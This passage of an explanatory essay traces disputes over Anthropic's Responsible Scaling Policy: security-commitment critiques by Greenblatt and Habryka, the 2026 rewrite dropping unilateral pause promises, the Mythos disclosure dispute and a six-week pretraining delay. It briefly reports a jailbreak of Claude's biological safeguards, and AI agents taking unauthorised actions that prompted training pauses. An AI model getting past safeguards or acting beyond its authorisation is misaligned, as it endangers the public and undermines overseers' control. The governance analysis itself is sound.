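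Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the main case against it. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had such access, and he guessed it could be a large share of the technical staff. If so, the exclusion also weakened protection against outsiders, because criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. He was most suspicious of the timing. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the security it had ready met only the new standard, it might have breached the old one for a time.

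Greenblatt also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security review might have found a weakness that the company guarded against until the policy changed. He did not claim to know which explanation was true, and his main complaint was that outsiders had no way to find out.

Anthropic's justification was that theft added little to the danger from amateurs making weapons, and that the dangers of automated AI research at this level did not depend on theft. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the first part but rejected the second. He argued that a model able to do a researcher's job could greatly help a less careful developer who stole it, and that ASL-3 security had to be enough for everything up to the much higher ASL-4 threshold. He also said most other AI companies had worse policies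 and that a temporary lapse over Claude Opus 4 would not have been very dangerous in itself.

In the discussion that followed, another commenter called such policies public relations. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic's employees did not see theirs that way, and that he guessed Amodei didn't either. But he mostly agreed that it had no binding force. If Anthropic's leaders wanted to proceed, he expected them to interpret the wording to allow it, edit the policy in some defensible way, or loosen it openly and blame less careful competitors, rather than break the rules outright. Lovely had asked Anthropic what a commitment was worth if the company could walk it back. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not simply update the policy at any time, because changes had to go through its formal procedure. But everyone with a formal vote in that procedure was part of Anthropic.

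In 2023, Habryka had expected Anthropic to complete its checklist and carry on, and no security pause became public in May 2025. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic would have met the original requirements in time, because it had changed them twice. Under the rule Habryka had written for his market, those changes counted towards a No resolution.

### Habryka's accusation of a breach

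Habryka made his own accusation in November 2025, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic a version of it one or two months earlier, and published it on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude.

Habryka started from the premise that model weights are only as secure as the companies that store them. Anthropic runs Claude in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and now Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered staff to take the weights, he thought the staff could probably do it, though at great risk to the company's business and reputation.

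One commenter disputed this, arguing that Amazon had designed its cloud systems so that no employee, however senior, could read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that undermined Amazon's claim. Habryka replied that Anthropic had itself published a report on the protections data centres would need against someone with full physical access, and that most of those protections were not yet standard. Both argued from general documents, and neither knew what Anthropic had arranged with its hosts.

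His next premise was that the policy covered such an attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It excluded about ten non-state groups that had the resources of a state and could devise new kinds of attack. Habryka argued that the hosts did not belong among these groups because they would not need new kinds of attack, and that if Amazon and Google were included, it would be hard to keep the list to ten.

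Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach, though he did not think its conduct especially reckless. He was not even sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world, since companies that fear theft may hesitate to invest in a race. He said he cared about "the RSP meaning anything at all".

Several people found the scenario absurd, because a host caught stealing from its own customer would face criminal charges and enormous losses. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely. He estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and compared the possible scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But he said Anthropic had promised to withstand a class of attackers, whether or not they were likely to try. That answers the objection about likelihood but doesn't settle who belongs to the class.

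Clinton answered that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in all cloud environments and had made no exceptions for any host. Habryka asked whether this meant that the hosts could not extract the weights even with an executive's support, and said that if so, he would agree that Anthropic was complying. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky also said that the scenario was out of scope.

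That defence works only if people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft count as "insiders", a word Anthropic had not defined. Karnofsky cited a definition from the American government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to him to support this broad reading. Habryka had asked five to fifteen people, many with some background in security, and none outside Anthropic read it that way. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. He was 75 per cent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. The policy gives him some support, since it lists "internal employees" as a group of attackers and separately requires Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment will meet the standard.

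Karnofsky then narrowed his position. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone authorised to access the weights, and could not find out, even after asking around, why the text referred to systems that process them. On his reading, a host's employees who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights were in scope after all, so Anthropic would be complying only if its defences could stop them. His impression was that the defences could, but he said that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

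The exchange therefore moved from what a word meant to a fact about security that Anthropic would not discuss in public. Habryka did not prove a breach, and his claim that there was "probably" one depends on a guess about what the hosts' staff could do. He made a stronger case that the policy was unclear, since one of Anthropic's senior people could not explain its wording. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for the large hosting companies, or at least a definition of "insider". Karnofsky promised to argue for clearer text in the next version, and said the dispute had made him doubt whether such a detailed policy was a good idea.

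## Version 3.0 and the charge of a broken promise, 2026

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite of the RSP a month later. Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026. Earlier revisions had changed thresholds, safeguards and exceptions, but this one dropped the idea that Anthropic would pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* Karnofsky called this the biggest change in the policy. He also wrote that the old RSP had made it easy to think Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

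### What changed, and why

The old policy matched each dangerous ability with safeguards that Anthropic itself had to have in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps a similar list, but as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

Anthropic sets out its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its progress in public. One early goal was to attack its own systems, probably with automated methods, more effectively than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another was to keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

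Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall assessment of the danger and any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. Outside experts don't have to review the reports until models become much more capable. Karnofsky said independent reviewers were hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. One reader noticed that Anthropic must weigh risks against benefits in each report, but that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer don't have to follow the result.

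Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. RAND had called its top security level "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

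Karnofsky's main concern was that the rules were doing harm. The poor prospects for regulation were not news to him. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, when the company would have to protect the weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or limiting its business so severely that the effect would be similar. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have been so damaging that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

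He did credit the old policy with one partial success, making Claude harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help with weapons. Habryka doubted this and guessed that about ten hours' work would defeat any model's safeguards. But his example turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which the relevant safeguards did not cover, and he accepted that he might be wrong. One of the people behind that example then said they had later got past the biological safeguards too, in roughly 40 hours, and that Anthropic had fixed the weakness.

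### Habryka's charge

Habryka replied under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. When he questioned them about the capability frontier, he said, they almost always contrasted any vague promises about it with the RSP, which they described as an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. He therefore called the move from fixed conditions to public goals "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

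He acknowledged that the policy had always allowed revisions, but he was angry that employees had routinely dismissed people who predicted that Anthropic would make them. He quoted Hubinger's 2023 reply to Akash as a public example. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time, and that the condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea.

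He illustrated this with a privacy policy. A LessWrong user worries that the site might pass private messages to third parties. Habryka replies that the policy clearly commits the site never to do so, and that the user can't have read it. A week later he invokes "sub-entry 58", which lets him change the policy, and sends the messages to strangers. When the user protests, he says he was only describing the policy as it stood at the time.

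The comparison is too harsh, since Anthropic changed its policy after more than two years and announced the change openly. But it shows why the right to amend a policy doesn't settle the argument. In the comparison, the user was asking whether to trust the site, and a confident answer about the current wording was misleading if the site's operators felt free to change it.

Habryka's position also has a difficulty. If the policy commits Anthropic to nothing because Anthropic can rewrite it at will, then rewriting it breaks no promise. His charge makes most sense if the promise was what employees told people about the policy, in which case it matters who those employees were and whether they had the authority to speak for the company.

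He also objected that the policy now depended on what competitors did. Employees had told him, at most, that Anthropic would revise the RSP as it learned what worked. None had said that Anthropic would keep to the policy only if other companies adopted something similar. He called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

Habryka said he had told people for years that Anthropic could not keep state hackers out and would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. Employees answered that he lacked the expertise and should defer to Clinton, who they said believed the company was on track. Karnofsky's post largely confirms Habryka's prediction. One commenter objected that the American government already trusted Claude with classified information. Others replied that the servers handling that information might well be secure, but Anthropic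 also kept the weights in many data centres connected to the internet.

Habryka thinks this false confidence did damage. He recalled people, whom he didn't name, arguing that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he warned that China would steal the weights, they rejected the warning because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Another participant, who had often discussed this level of security with funders and policy researchers, had never heard anyone cite the RSP as a reason to pursue it.

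Habryka had thought that Anthropic would have to either "implode itself" or drastically change its security promises. He was glad that Karnofsky's post offered a kind of reckoning with them, and he now mostly wants candour from Anthropic. He drafted the answer he thinks Hubinger should have given in 2023, which said that the RSP was an internal document published for transparency, and that Anthropic promised only to announce changes and pass them through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also asked Karnofsky to publish a private document on when a unilateral pause would be justified, because he expects such a time to come.

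He concluded that the strategy of if-then commitments had failed: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He wants safety advocates to tell policymakers directly that AI could destroy humanity, and to campaign for measures that slow its development immediately, such as legal liability for harm, limits on new data centres and taxes on chips. One commenter who had disagreed with him about RSPs conceded that Habryka's view had "aged better than mine".

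Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that political support for slowing AI had been weak in every form, which was an even stronger reason not to campaign for an immediate pause. Testing models for dangerous abilities had at least changed how companies behaved. Habryka had also overstated his case by writing that no company or country had signed up to if-then commitments. Another commenter pointed out that under the European Union's code of practice, companies proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. That is an if-then condition, though the companies make the determination themselves.

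### The replies from Anthropic's staff

Karnofsky said that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. He had wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. These goals didn't need unbreakable promises, since a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. His 2023 writing supports this account, because it presented conditional pausing as a route to regulation. But he didn't work at Anthropic then, so his hopes for RSPs in general don't establish what Anthropic promised in its own, and Anthropic told the British government that its commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

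He also said that escape clauses had always been part of the idea. METR's first post on RSPs did suggest one, which would have let a company keep scaling if its competitors' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted the alternatives. The company would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic added its own clause in 2024, too late to qualify what people had already heard.

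In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause. Karnofsky said that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but he feared that nobody would react to a declaration under the clause, and that other companies would learn they could scrap commitments that became inconvenient. Those companies might learn the same thing from the rewrite. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical, agrees with Karnofsky on the timing, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking the commitments officially now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later.

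Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is that the old rules distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. These assessments were becoming harder. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". One critic replied that a company tempted to understate danger by fear of a pause is unfit to govern itself, and that removing the pause leaves it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky answered that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like a person's reluctance to admit a mistake, and that no executive had imposed it. Both arguments have merit. Anthropic may well write more honest reports when less depends on them, but an alarming report no longer requires it to pause.

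Karnofsky rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the RSP whenever it liked, since this revision had taken about a year of hard work. That is good evidence that major rewrites are slow, but Anthropic can make smaller changes quickly, as it did when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky wants revisions to be somewhat difficult, but easier than this one was.

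When another commenter said that people had relied on the promise and chosen careers because of it, Karnofsky was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who acted on it. His point is fair for private assurances, since Habryka names few of the employees he spoke to. The public evidence for those assurances consists mainly of Hubinger's comments, one of which Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another employee, marked with an "agree" reaction. The company's own promise is easier to establish, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which remained in force until the rewrite, calls the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

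Hubinger said Habryka had misused his words. In 2023, Hubinger was answering a claim that the RSP left the conditions for a pause unclear, and he had shown that they were "right in the text". He said that whether Anthropic might change the text was a separate question. He added that he had always said RSPs depended on governments turning them into law. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

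He is right about the law, which was central to his 2023 post. His account of the exchange is less convincing. Akash had asked when Anthropic "would actually pause", and Hubinger's answer went beyond the wording of the policy. Hubinger also said Anthropic had committed to develop conditions "that will halt scaling after ASL-3". A reader would naturally take that as a statement of what the company would do.

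These exchanges reflect a disagreement about whether a company should keep a promise once keeping it looks harmful. One commenter, who seemed to have inside knowledge of Anthropic but did not speak for it, expected AI companies to pause only when they would have wanted to without a commitment. Another replied that this defeats the purpose of a commitment because, as with nuclear deterrence, a threat or promise influences others only if they expect the maker to follow through even when doing so hurts the maker. This commenter argued that a credible promise from Anthropic might have helped prevent the race. Karnofsky doubts this because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, even a credible promise would have done very little to restrain them.

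### The Mythos dispute and later versions

A dispute over compliance with version 3.0 soon followed. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its latest Risk Report when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, the day it issued the policy, and published the discussion, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), 42 days later, on 7 April.

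*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic breached the policy. Many companies in Anthropic's launch programme, which includes Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using Mythos for several weeks when Anthropic announced on 7 April that over 40 more organisations had access. Anthropic appeared to treat this as a public deployment. According to the post, there was no principled reason to count the later group's access but not the earlier group's.

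A commenter named Rohin, who doesn't work at Anthropic, thought that "public deployment" naturally meant access for the general public, which the general public didn't have. Others replied that Anthropic had cited the public deployment rule when it explained why it was publishing the discussion. That is good evidence of how Anthropic understood the rule, although the policy didn't define "public deployment", just as it hadn't defined "insider" in the earlier security dispute.

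The author found the 30-day charge less clear. The period began only when Anthropic "determined" that the model posed significant extra risks, and the policy set no deadline for deciding this. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", which might or might not count as significant. The author thought the lapse barely affected the danger from AI, but worried about a company that couldn't reliably follow its own checklist.

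Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, when it issued version 3.4. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it clarified that it was free to pause development even when the RSP did not require it to. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic changed its rules on updates about individual models between reports, the subject of the Mythos dispute.

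The new reports do give outsiders information about models they can't use. The August 2026 report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was the kind of pause that Anthropic's critics had doubted it would ever make. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).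 Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a real commercial cost for safety, at least for a few weeks. It also fits Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without a rule forcing it to. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would have followed the old rule under pressure. A written commitment matters when leaders want to continue and it requires them to stop. In November the leaders wanted to wait, and they chose the standard, the starting date and the length of the delay themselves. The harder test of the old policy would have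 come at ASL-4, but Anthropic replaced the policy before deciding that any model had reached the thresholds where Karnofsky expected a pause.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related criticism in September, after Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training because their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. He told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the November delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its leaders will again decide whether the progress is good enough.
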